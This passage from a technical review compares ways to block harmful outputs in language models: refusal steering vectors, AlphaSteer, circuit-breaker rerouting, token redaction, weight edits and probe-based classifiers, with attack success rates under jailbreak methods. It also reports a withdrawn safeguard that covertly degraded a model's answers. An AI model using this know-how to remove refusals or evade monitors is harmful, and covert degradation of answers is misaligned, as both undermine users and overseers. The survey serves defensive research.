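| Vector A | 3 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 51 / 10 | 81 / 34 | 83 / 83 | 63 / 99 |
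| Vector B | 4 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 53 / 0 | 85 / 2 | 91 / 29 | 74 / 77 |

At strength 8 the two vectors were about equally effective, but vector A ruined a third of the answers and vector B only 2%. At strength 12 even the intended behaviour became rarer. So a strength that works for one vector can be far too high for another with the same purpose.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* proposes calculating the strength separately for each activation. Let $\mu_{\text{acc}}$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ be the average activations for accepted and refused prompts. The strength is then

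$$\alpha = \frac{\min\big(\lVert h - \mu_{\text{acc}} \rVert,\ \lVert h - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert\big)}{\lVert v \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the nearer average is 6 units away and $v$ has length 2, $\alpha$ is about 3 and the activation moves about 6 units. The rule keeps the activation within a region that the example prompts cover. However, an activation close to the average accepted prompt gets only a small push, and that could include a harmful request disguised well enough to look ordinary.

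The same method steers only the prompt and the first token of the answer, on the grounds that this token largely determines what follows. Steering this briefly may not be enough for some models. Kompella and Mahajan found that in Sarvam-30B, the effect of a single push had disappeared by the output.

Even with a good value of $\alpha$, a vector added to every prompt also makes the model refuse harmless ones. CAST limits this with its gate, whereas AlphaSteer builds selectivity into the formula for the vector.

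### A vector that vanishes on ordinary prompts

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one that it computes from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h.$$

$\Delta$ is a matrix learned separately for each steered layer, and $\lambda$ is the strength. Let the columns of $H_b$ be activations from benign prompts and the columns of $H_m$ activations from malicious ones. The matrix should satisfy

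$$\Delta H_b = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta H_m \approx R,$$

where every column of $R$ is the refusal vector $r$. Benign activations then stay where they are, and malicious ones move towards refusal.

The condition on the left is the null-space constraint. The null space of $H_b$ contains every vector at right angles to all the benign activations. If each row of $\Delta$ is in this null space, $\Delta$ maps every benign activation, and any weighted sum of them, to zero.

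To impose the constraint, Sheng and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^{\top}$, a set of perpendicular directions that together span the activation space. The eigenvalue of each one measures how far the benign activations extend along it. Collecting the directions with an eigenvalue of zero in a matrix $\hat U$ gives the projection

$$P = \hat U \hat U^{\top},$$

which removes everything in an activation that lies along directions the benign prompts use. They then write $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ and choose $\tilde\Delta$ to minimise

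$$\lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R \rVert + \beta \lVert \tilde\Delta P \rVert.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the refusal vector for malicious prompts. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises large entries to limit overfitting. The problem has an exact solution, so it needs no step-by-step training.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, every benign activation lies on the horizontal axis, and the only malicious example is $(3, 2)$. The projection removes the horizontal part and leaves $(0, 2)$. Without the penalty, the solution adds $r$ times half the vertical coordinate to each activation. It leaves a benign activation at $(4, 0)$ unchanged, adds $r$ to the malicious example, and adds half of $r$ to a new prompt's activation at $(4, 1)$.

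Real benign activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so a large sample has few or no eigenvalues of exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest eigenvalues, up to a chosen percentage of the total, as zero, which makes the push on benign prompts small but not always zero. The constraint also depends on the benign sample. *PatchBench* (2026) says the steering term vanishes for benign prompts whose activations lie in the span of the benign training set, so an unusual harmless request could still get a push. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a related method for models that process images and text lost some ordinary performance when the benign sample was small.

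AlphaSteer is simpler than a learned matrix makes it sound. Because all the columns of $R$ are the same vector, the solution reduces to

$$\Delta h = (w \cdot h)\, r,$$

where $w$ is a single list of weights. Only the size and sign of the push depend on the prompt, and its direction is always that of $r$. In effect, AlphaSteer combines a refusal vector with a linear probe that has no threshold. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) criticises it on similar grounds, arguing that one linear direction applied everywhere adapts poorly to different kinds of attack.

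This form can fail when $w \cdot h$ is negative, because the hook then pushes the activation away from refusal. In the two-number example, a prompt at $(3, -2)$ would get $-r$. DSAS avoids this because its strength is never negative. AlphaSteer does not prevent a negative score for a kind of prompt absent from both training sets.

### How selective AlphaSteer proved to be

Sheng and colleagues applied seven known attacks to 100 harmful AdvBench questions and had GPT-4o judge whether the defence blocked them. The table gives, in order, the average percentage of attacks blocked, the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest questions answered, and accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics problems.

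| Model | Version | Attacks blocked | Safe questions answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unmodified | 48.0 | 92.4 | 81 |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 | 4.0 | 65 |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unmodified | 20.6 | 97.2 | 96 |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unmodified | 24.7 | 82.0 | 79 |
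| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 99.4 | 6.0 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 79 |

AlphaSteer blocked nearly as many attacks as the plain vector, with almost no side effects on these tests. It improved on the unmodified model under every attack, so negative scores can't have been common there. It did worst against the Cipher attack on Llama, where it blocked 63% of requests and the plain vector blocked all of them. The refusal vector evidently works on those prompts, so $w \cdot h$ was probably too small, which would mean that a method without a switch can still fail to detect a harmful request.

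CAST did much worse in the same comparison. It scored zero on GSM8K and on a harder mathematics test in all three models. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the gate misclassifying mathematics problems as malicious prompts. Lee and colleagues had found few false alarms, but they tested general instructions. Zero scores in every model could reflect a badly chosen threshold as much as a weakness of CAST.

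Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, who developed DSAS, found that it gave a better trade-off than AlphaSteer in all three models they tested, with the largest gap in Qwen2.5 7B. They also consider AlphaSteer harder to interpret because it depends on three linked estimation steps, although a developer could read the score $w \cdot h$ as directly as a DSAS probe's output. Each group compared its own method with competitors, so neither ranking is independent. Sheng and colleagues also say they don't know how well AlphaSteer works on larger models or on reasoning models.

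### Rerouting harmful representations

In representation rerouting, the main "circuit breaker" method of Zou and colleagues, the researchers choose two layers in advance, without locating a circuit, and train the model so that its activations there change whenever it processes harmful text. The changed weights are always in use, with no gate or hook, but the training is meant to make their effect depend on the content.

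The training uses two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by a model without safeguards. Llama 3 normally refuses such requests, so its activations on them might represent refusing instead of writing harmful text. For this model, the researchers therefore included harmful answers with the requests removed. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, it also contains refusals of harmful requests, so that the model keeps refusing them.

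Let $a(x)$ be the original model's activation on a text $x$ and $a'(x)$ the activation of the model in training. For a harmful text $x_s$, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(a(x_s), a'(x_s))\big).$$

At the start the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1. Training reduces it towards 0, where the new activation is orthogonal (at right angles) to the original one. The maximum stops the training at that point. Without it, training would keep changing the new activation until it pointed the opposite way, and an exactly reversed vector still carries the original information.

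For a text $x_r$ from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert a(x_r) - a'(x_r) \rVert_2.$$

The weights on the two losses change during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = c\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + c\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r,$$

with $c$ a constant. At the beginning only the rerouting loss counts. Halfway through, it has three times the weight of the retain loss, and at the end the weights are equal. The model thus learns to disrupt harmful text early on, and the retain loss increasingly limits the damage to everything else.

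Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small additional matrices (LoRA adapters) in every layer up to the 20th. The training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. It reduced Llama 3 8B's compliance with harmful requests by about 90% on the researchers' own set of attacks.

The loss pushes the activations away from their original direction but not towards a meaningful new one. This helps explain why, when an attack gets past the model's refusal, the answer typically starts on the harmful content and then turns into meaningless text. In other cases, the activations change before the model has written anything, while it is still reading an opening that the attacker supplied. Training the activations towards a refusal direction, or towards the signal that ends an answer, might produce a cleaner result, but the researchers left both for future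 work. They did try random targets, but in Llama 3 some versions failed to train at all, and the one that worked was less robust than the orthogonal loss.

### Stopping the answer

Zou and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't change the model's weights. They trained a probe on activations from the same two sets and ran it on every token of the answer. If any token scored as harmful, the system stopped generating and replaced the answer with a refusal message.

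For a fair comparison, the probe's threshold was set so that it interrupted about as many harmless conversations as rerouting did. A probe made from a small neural network blocked attacks nearly as well as rerouting did, although the attackers didn't know about the probe. Much of the benefit can therefore come from checking the whole answer, without any retraining.

Halting is easy to explain to users but awkward on a service that displays each word as the model writes it. When the probe fires, the user has already read everything before the flagged token. To prevent this, the service would have to hold back some text until the probe had checked it, and even then the probe might fire only after several harmful sentences.

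### Hiding only the harmful words

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HiddenGuard*, tried to keep the useful parts of an answer by hiding individual tokens. They objected to all-or-nothing refusals, such as a model that declines to help with a "killer slideshow" because it takes the phrase literally. Their system has two detectors that read the model's activations. One produces a score $s$ for the text as a whole, and a small transformer called the router gives each token $j$ a score $r_j$ based on its context. The rule for each token is

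$$\text{display}_j = \begin{cases} \text{[REDACTED]}, & \text{if } s > \tau \text{ and } r_j > \xi, \\ \text{the token itself}, & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ and $\xi$ are thresholds. A word that sounds violent in a harmless text should therefore stay visible, because the overall score doesn't pass its threshold.

HiddenGuard redacts tokens in what the user sees but disables nothing in the model, which continues from the original tokens. This keeps the rest of the answer fluent, but the model still writes the harmful text, and anyone who runs it without the filter can read that text.

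The detector for whole texts was right more than 99.9% of the time on Mei and colleagues' test data, but finding the exact words was harder. On the stricter of two measures, the router for Llama 3 8B missed about 13% of what it should have hidden, and about 15% of what it hid was harmless. As defined, the router also uses tokens that come after the one it is scoring. A live service would therefore have to delay showing each token until the later ones were generated, but the procedure the researchers give prints each token immediately.

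An answer with gaps may also reveal more than a refusal does. The visible text can show the order of the steps and what kind of information is missing, and a determined user could look up the missing information elsewhere. Counting the hidden tokens doesn't measure how useful the rest of the answer is.

### Steering towards a safe answer

A safer answer on the same topic could be more useful than a refusal or redacted text. *SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a character in a crime game. The character has to discuss crime, so a stock refusal would spoil the game, but it shouldn't give players real instructions.

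For each category of harm $c$, they compute a vector that points from unsafe text to safe text:

$$\omega_c = \operatorname{mean}\big(a(x_{\text{safe}})\big) - \operatorname{mean}\big(a(x_{\text{unsafe}, c})\big).$$

Here $a(x)$ is the average output of a layer's attention block over the tokens of text $x$. During generation, a hook adds $m\,\omega_c$ to the same layer at every token, with $m$ setting the strength. The arithmetic is almost the same as for a refusal vector, but the examples contrast safe and unsafe text instead of refused and answered prompts. One variant keeps only the longest half of the difference vectors between safe and unsafe text, on the theory that small differences mostly add noise.

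The hook has no gate, so in a full conditional scheme a detector would also have to choose the category. The vectors may also encode some refusal. In another variant, Ghosh and colleagues limited the safe examples to conversations whose answers contained some form of refusal, because this kept the steered answers closer to the topic.

Researchers tested steering on a set of harmful questions, using GPT-4 to judge safety and a separate model to rate quality from about 0 to 4. In Llama 3 8B, the best settings reduced unsafe answers from 80–92.5% to zero in all three categories tested. The effect on quality depended on which safe examples were used. With harmless versions of the harmful questions, the coherence of answers in the hate and violence category fell from 2.97 to 1.87. With general Alpaca instructions, it fell only from 2.95 to 2.73, and helpfulness rose from 1.01 to 1.22. Steering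 was less reliable in Llama-2 7B, where unsafe answers about adult content fell only from 70% to 60%.

These results are better evidence for safety than for usefulness, since a helpfulness score of 1.22 is still low. The reported percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that each category had only about 40 questions. The chat version of Llama-2 7B scored higher on helpfulness, at 3.0 to 3.5, but steering raised that score in two categories and lowered it in the third.

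In one example from the paper, the model is asked for the easiest way to win a fight. The unsteered model suggested killing the opponent and then repeated itself. The steered model advised fighting fair, staying calm and contacting the police afterwards if necessary. This answer was much safer and stayed on topic, but it rambled and gave little practical advice. In other cases steering failed, and the model still gave unsafe answers or drifted into fictional stories. Ghosh and colleagues say the method isn't good enough to be a service's only safety filter.

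*AltSteer* (2026) steers the model first towards a refusal and then, as the answer continues, towards a constructive alternative. The user should learn clearly what the model won't do and still get something useful. Refusing first also reduces the risk that staying on topic leads the model to partly answer the harmful request.

### Which failure is better for the user?

The proposal to disable a harmful circuit does not specify what the model should write instead. B-TAP offers the most direct evidence of what happens without steering. Orgad and colleagues found that a pruned model falls back on refusing, even when an attacker has written the start of a harmful answer, and that it often writes incoherent or degenerate text if it can no longer refuse.

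Pruning commonly produces degenerate text. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) measures degeneration partly by how often an answer repeats the same four-token sequences, and finds that removing whole layers often increases it. One model with a single layer removed gave a valid answer and then kept rambling. Gibberish alone is therefore weak evidence that a defender has disabled something specific to harm. B-TAP's result is more informative because the pruned models still did well on most ordinary tasks.

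Gibberish is as useless to an attacker as a refusal, and it does not depend on a refusal mechanism that someone with white-box access can remove. But it is much worse than a refusal for an ordinary user who triggers the block by mistake. A user who gets a refusal knows to rephrase the question or look elsewhere, whereas broken text looks like a software fault.

In a test by Zou and colleagues, rerouting raised the number of harmless requests that Llama 3 failed to answer from 11 to 31 out of 500 (2.2% to 6.2%). They had to measure how predictable the text was as well as search for refusal phrases, because a phrase search alone would have missed incoherent answers.

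When the gate fires on a harmless request, a safe answer would serve the user better than any other outcome. Someone preparing for a boxing match, for example, could still learn something from a cautious reply about winning fights. But safe answers are also the hardest outcome to check, because a tester has to read each one for harmful details that a plain refusal wouldn't contain. They therefore suit ambiguous requests, such as many about health or law, better than requests where even a partial answer could be dangerous.

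A developer can also combine these outputs. Llama 3 with rerouting still refuses most harmful requests in the normal way, and its text breaks down mainly when an attack gets past that refusal. The activation vectors usually become much longer when the breakdown begins. Zou and colleagues suggest detecting this change with a probe, then stopping the answer and telling the user that the system has flagged the request as harmful.

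## Should the block be a hook at run time or a change to the weights?

A refusal vector, AlphaSteer and a halting probe all need extra code that runs alongside the model on every request. Representation rerouting avoids this by training the change into the weights, but it trains adapters in every layer up to the 20th. Kasliwal and colleagues designed C-ΔΘ to make a small permanent change. It edits only the refusal components that an EAP-IG search selects, and produces an ordinary model file that runs without a gate or a hook.

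### Two fine-tunes and a subtraction

The edit starts from 700 harmful prompts in one category and two copies of the model. The researchers train one copy to reply with stock refusals, such as "I must politely decline", and the other to reply with stock openings of compliance, such as "Sure! Allow me to". During training, a mask $\Pi$ of zeros and ones multiplies the gradient, so that only the selected components can change:

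$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \leftarrow \Pi \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}.$$

If $\theta^+$ stands for the weights of the refusing copy, $\theta^-$ for those of the complying copy and $\theta_0$ for the original weights, the edited model is

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-).$$

The selected components are usually 15% of those in the second matrix of the MLPs, which amounts to under 5% of the model's weights.

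The subtraction cancels what both copies learned, such as a habit of writing short stock phrases. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.53 in the refusing copy and 0.49 in the complying one. The difference is 0.04, so with $\alpha = 2.5$ the edited weight becomes $0.50 + 2.5 \times 0.04 = 0.60$, well above its value in either copy. The researchers used values of $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 3.6.

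Neither copy sees a harmless prompt during this training, so nothing in it directly teaches the model to keep answering ordinary requests. The edit can still be selective because its effect depends on the input. If the edit adds $\Delta W$ to a matrix $W$, an input $a$ now produces

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \Delta W a,$$

and the extra term is small for any input that $\Delta W$ maps close to zero. The search should help here, since it favours components whose activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts.

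Like the steering method AlphaSteer, Beniwal and Singh's rank-one weight edit adds a fixed vector multiplied by a score computed from the input. A weight edit can therefore include a gradual gate, but a matrix can't apply a sharp threshold by itself.

C-ΔΘ trains only on the first few words of an answer, so it may share the weakness that Qi and colleagues found in ordinary refusal training. Kasliwal and colleagues chose carefully where to edit the model, but the training goal gives little reason to expect the edited model to return to refusing once an attacker has got past those first words.

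### Thirty comparisons

The researchers compared C-ΔΘ with a refusal vector applied to every prompt, with CAST, and with weight steering, which also subtracts one fine-tuned copy from another but trains adapters in all the linear layers. They tested three Llama and three Gemma models with one to twelve billion parameters, using 500 prompts for each of the five categories and 500 harmless instructions. The table gives averages over the six models, calculated from their full results. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

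| Category | Unmodified | Vector on every prompt | CAST | Weight steering | C-ΔΘ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 35.2 / 0.9 | 81.4 / 43.4 | 70.5 / 15.5 | 83.2 / 17.6 | 83.5 / 3.7 |
| Hate | 56.8 / 0.9 | 80.9 / 43.4 | 79.3 / 9.7 | 82.8 / 11.4 | 82.6 / 1.8 |
| Health | 12.0 / 0.9 | 71.5 / 43.4 | 53.3 / 6.8 | 58.0 / 18.5 | 49.4 / 5.7 |
| Legal | 3.3 / 0.9 | 59.7 / 43.4 | 41.2 / 11.8 | 35.7 / 8.9 | 33.1 / 5.3 |
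| Sexual | 8.7 / 0.9 | 69.9 / 43.4 | 53.8 / 7.8 | 58.0 / 13.7 | 62.9 / 4.5 |

C-ΔΘ refused the fewest harmless prompts in every category. It refused about as many crime and hate prompts as weight steering did, but fewer health and legal prompts than CAST did.

The comparison with weight steering is good evidence for restricting the edit to selected components. The researchers set the strength of weight steering so that it would refuse about as many harmful prompts as C-ΔΘ. Where the rates are close, weight steering can refuse far more harmless prompts. On crime prompts in Llama 3.2 3B, weight steering refused 80.8% of harmful prompts and 37.4% of harmless ones, compared with 80.4% and 1.8% for C-ΔΘ. Across the 30 combinations of model and category, weight steering refused more than 10% of harmless prompts in 16, and C-ΔΘ did so in one. The two methods also differed in learning rate and training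 time, so the restriction may not account for the whole gap. Edits to the lowest-scored components also produced refusals in several cases, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right components rather than from changing fewer weights.

CAST's averages hide two opposite failures. With CAST, Llama 3.2 3B refused only 9.8% of sexual prompts, compared with 59.0% when it always received the vector and 1.6% when unmodified. The vector worked when applied, so the gate must have stayed shut for most of these prompts. If the prompts it missed were otherwise typical, it opened for about one in seven. In Llama 3.2 1B, CAST's refusal rates for crime are identical to those for constant steering, at 65.4% of harmful prompts and 48.6% of harmless ones. This suggests the gate was open for every prompt, but Kasliwal and colleagues don't confirm this, and a copying error in the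 table would look the same.

Poor settings may explain both failures. Lee and colleagues chose a separate layer and threshold for each category, whereas Kasliwal and colleagues list only one layer and one threshold per model. For hate speech, CAST refused 70.8% of harmful prompts and 1.0% of harmless ones in the same small Llama model, so a gate can work there.

CAST did best in Llama 3.1 8B, the one model for which the researchers say they took the steering layers and strength from Lee and colleagues. There it refused an average of 58.7% of harmful prompts and 2.2% of harmless ones, while C-ΔΘ refused 51.9% and 2.8%. Of all 30 combinations, C-ΔΘ was better on both measures in nine, CAST was better on both in four, and the other 17 were mixed. The experiment shows that C-ΔΘ depends less on well-chosen settings than this version of CAST, but it doesn't show that a weight edit is inherently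 more selective than a well-tuned gate.

The measurements have other limits. Kasliwal and colleagues used a single random seed, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. They cut every answer off at 50 tokens, which is too short to show whether a model refuses and then complies. An answer counted as a refusal if either an automated refusal detector or Llama 3.1 8B labelled it as one. Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the six models in the test, so it judged some of its own answers. The researchers tested no attacks and warn that the gains may not hold when users adapt their prompts.

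### What the hook costs the operator

A model with edited weights runs at the same speed as the original. With a hook, the serving software has to read or change activations partway through the computation, and Kasliwal and colleagues point out that this can interfere with the optimisations in fast serving systems. They also claim that at production scale, the accumulated overhead of a hook exceeds the one-time overhead of their edit within days, but they give no timings to support this.

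A hook adds little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, that a linear probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate four-billion-parameter classifier would need about eight billion. Adding a vector to a few layers also takes little computation. The main difficulty with a hook is therefore the engineering work, which matters more to a small team using standard software than to a company that writes its own.

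A hook is easier to undo than a weight edit. An operator can turn it off for one request, one customer or everyone without changing the model. Undoing an edit means replacing the model file on every machine, which is simple if the operator kept the original but can't be done for a single request. Easy reversal is valuable because both methods can make the model's output worse. When Beniwal and Singh strongly suppressed the selected layers of Llama 3.2 3B at run time, perplexity rose from 13 to 135. A strong weight edit to ten layers of Gemma 2B raised it from 30 to 1,745 and increased the share of outputs that PolyGuard marked as unsafe by 21 percentage points.

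A weight edit is easier to inspect than a hook because it is fixed. Anyone with the original and edited model files can list the changed weights, and the operator can test exactly the model that users will get. With a hook, an auditor also has to check the gate, its threshold and the serving software, any of which can change without a new model. But a gate leaves a record each time it opens, so the operator can count how often this happens, read a sample of the flagged requests and estimate how many were false alarms. An edit leaves no such record, so the operator can only infer from the model's answers how often it has affected ordinary users.

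The hook is also easier to update when policy changes. An operator can block a new topic by adding another condition vector, and different customers can have different rules on the same model. With C-ΔΘ, each new category needs a new search, two more fine-tunes and another round of tests. The one attempt to merge two edits weakened both.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic released Fable to the public in June 2026 with extra safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It lifts the relevant safeguards for Mythos, which only vetted partners can use. If the safeguards were in the weights, Anthropic would have to maintain two models.

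### When the weights leave the building

All these advantages depend on the operator controlling the machines that run the model. Anyone who downloads released weights can run them without the hook, whereas an edit to the weights is included in every copy.

The edit protects only if people can't get the unedited model. Kasliwal and colleagues edited Llama and Gemma models whose original weights are already public, so anyone can avoid the edit by downloading the original. Their method could add protection if a developer edits a model before first releasing it. They also warn that someone with the weights could use the same tools to suppress refusals, and suggest that researchers consider withholding the most detailed results of the search.

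A developer that only hosts its model has little reason to give up the flexibility of a gate, but one that releases its weights has to build the protection into them. Many developers do both, and they could edit the weights of the released model and put a gate on the hosted one.

### Probes that block or escalate

The systems that large developers describe in most detail read activations but leave them unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues built one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations throughout each exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, trained from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too. The system then combines their scores before the sigmoid function turns them into probabilities:

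$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Because a high probe score leads only to a second check, the probe can afford many false alarms.

A probe that reads an answer as the model writes it is hard to train, because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless text, and only one may later become harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared beginning, although nothing in it is dangerous yet. Cunningham and colleagues first average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They then weight the error at each position $t$ by

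$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how strongly high scores dominate. With $\tau = 1$, a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can then give the harmless beginning a low score at almost no penalty, whereas a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalised heavily.

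On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, attacks succeeded against the probe alone about 1.4% of the time, nearly as low a rate as against the Haiku classifier. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

Anthropic ran the full system on real traffic for a month from December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. In about 1,700 hours of paid attacks, testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. An earlier two-stage system without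 a probe had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. That rate predicts about two in 198,000, so the counts are too small to show that the probe made the system more robust. The results are still good evidence that the probe greatly reduced compute without an obvious loss of protection.

Google DeepMind has also put probes into live versions of its Gemini models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the main difficulty is long inputs, which are expensive to train on and make the problem with averaging worse. One of their solutions, MultiMax, passes each token through a small neural network to get a vector $y_j$, scores it in several ways, and keeps only the highest value of each score:

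$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j).$$

Here each $v_h$ is a learned direction. Ten thousand harmless tokens around a dangerous passage can't lower the result.

Kramár and colleagues also combine a probe with a general language model, but they escalate differently from Anthropic. A very low probe score lets the request through, a very high one flags it, and only requests with scores in between go to the language model. The combination used the language model about 8% of the time and made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. It cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model for everything. They say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

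Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar two-stage arrangement at OpenAI, where a fast classifier first checks whether the topic is sensitive. None of these systems silences a component or steers the model when a detector fires. Cunningham and colleagues list feeding the classifier's signal into the model's sampling as future work.

### The one reported use of steering

Anthropic has reported an intervention that does change the computation, but it didn't target harmful content. The original system card for Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a safeguard against requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure. Fable would still answer, but the safeguard would make its answers less effective through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", without telling the user. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and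 Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

This is the closest any of these developers has come to the full conditional scheme, in which a detector triggers a change inside the model. It also suggests a compromise between a hook and a permanent edit. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, and a server could load them only for flagged requests. Anthropic didn't say whether its safeguard worked this way, which of the three methods it relied on most, or how well any of them worked. The passage shows that a major developer considered steering practical enough for a public product, but it isn't evidence that steering stops determined users.

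The hidden safeguard lasted less than 48 hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers objected that a tool should either do what they ask or tell them that it won't. Anthropic apologised and replaced the safeguard with a visible one. Flagged requests now went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Willison quotes the company's promise that users would see this every time.

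The critics' objection applies to any hidden intervention, including one aimed at harmful content. If a false alarm makes an answer worse without telling the user, the user may rely on that answer, and the developer doesn't get the complaints that would reveal the mistake. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. According to a company statement in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of Fable sessions at launch involved no switch to another model, so nearly one in 20 could have involved one. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but would still block some harmless uses.

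Switching models achieves much of what disabling a circuit is meant to do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that blocked biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so can't help a malicious user as much. The user still gets a fluent answer from a working model, and nobody has to find the right components or worry about damaging them. Switching requires a second model that is capable enough to be useful but not to be dangerous. Like a hook, it also depends entirely on the detector, because a harmful request that the detector misses goes to the more capable model with nothing disabled.

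## Does the block hold against adversarial prompts?

An attacker can get past a gated block with a request that doesn't trigger the intervention, or by getting the model to write a harmful answer even when the intervention is active. Representation rerouting and B-TAP change the weights permanently and have no gate, so tests of them show how well an intervention works when it is always in place.

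### Rerouting and its re-evaluation

Rerouting trains a model to disrupt its own activations on harmful text. Zou and colleagues tested it on plain harmful requests and against nine attacks. They didn't train on any of the nine, but they did use ready-made attacks from the same benchmark to choose their settings. The table gives attack success rates before and after rerouting for plain requests and five of the attacks, with each attack described by the access it needs.

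| What the attacker needs | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain request) | 12.4% → 1.2% | 57.8% → 4.9% |
| Repeated queries | 18.7% → 7.5% | 69.5% → 23.3% |
| Control of the answer's opening | 84.9% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 4.9% |
| The model's gradients | 44.5% → 2.5% | 88.7% → 11.2% |
| Control of the input vectors | 80.4% → 9.6% | 92.1% → 15.7% |
| Control of the activations | 91.2% → 8.7% | 73.7% → 6.2% |
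| Average of all ten conditions | 38.1% → 3.8% | 76.7% → 9.8% |

Rerouting worked under every attack, but it also changed which attacks were most successful. The most successful attack on the rerouted Mistral model needed only repeated queries, and a company that hosts its own model has to expect attackers who can send them.

For comparison, Zou and colleagues tested R2D2, a Mistral model trained specifically to resist the gradient-based attack. That attack succeeded 7.8% of the time, less often than on the rerouted model, but repeated queries succeeded 59.9% of the time. This supports rerouting's main idea of targeting the harmful output instead of the attacks that lead to it.

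The protection carried over less well between categories of harm than between types of attack. When the researchers trained on one of six categories at a time, the model resisted attacks best within that category. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, gave better protection in the other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

Zou and colleagues also applied rerouting to a model that reads images. When an attacker with white-box access altered the image, rerouting reduced compliance with 133 harmful requests by 84%. In a test of 100 requests to take harmful actions with software tools, it reduced compliance by more than 80%, even when the attacker could force the model to begin the action.

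Weeks later, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) used white-box access to attack both rerouted models and reached a 100% success rate. They note, however, that such access matters mainly for open models and that the weakness isn't unique to circuit breakers.

The original rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for attackers who control the input vectors therefore came from the particular attack that Zou and colleagues ran. An attacker with this access could achieve more, so a developer who releases a rerouted model can't rely on those rates. The re-evaluation doesn't by itself overturn the results for attackers who can only send prompts, but Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations, and a real attacker can spread a request over several messages.

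### Settings, attempts and judges

Measured robustness also varies with the settings of a single attack. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, attacked the rerouted Llama 3 model by controlling its input vectors, using six settings. The success rate averaged 38.7% but ranged from 27% to 54%, so a tester who tried only one setting could have reported either extreme.

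An attacker doesn't have to choose one setting in advance. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

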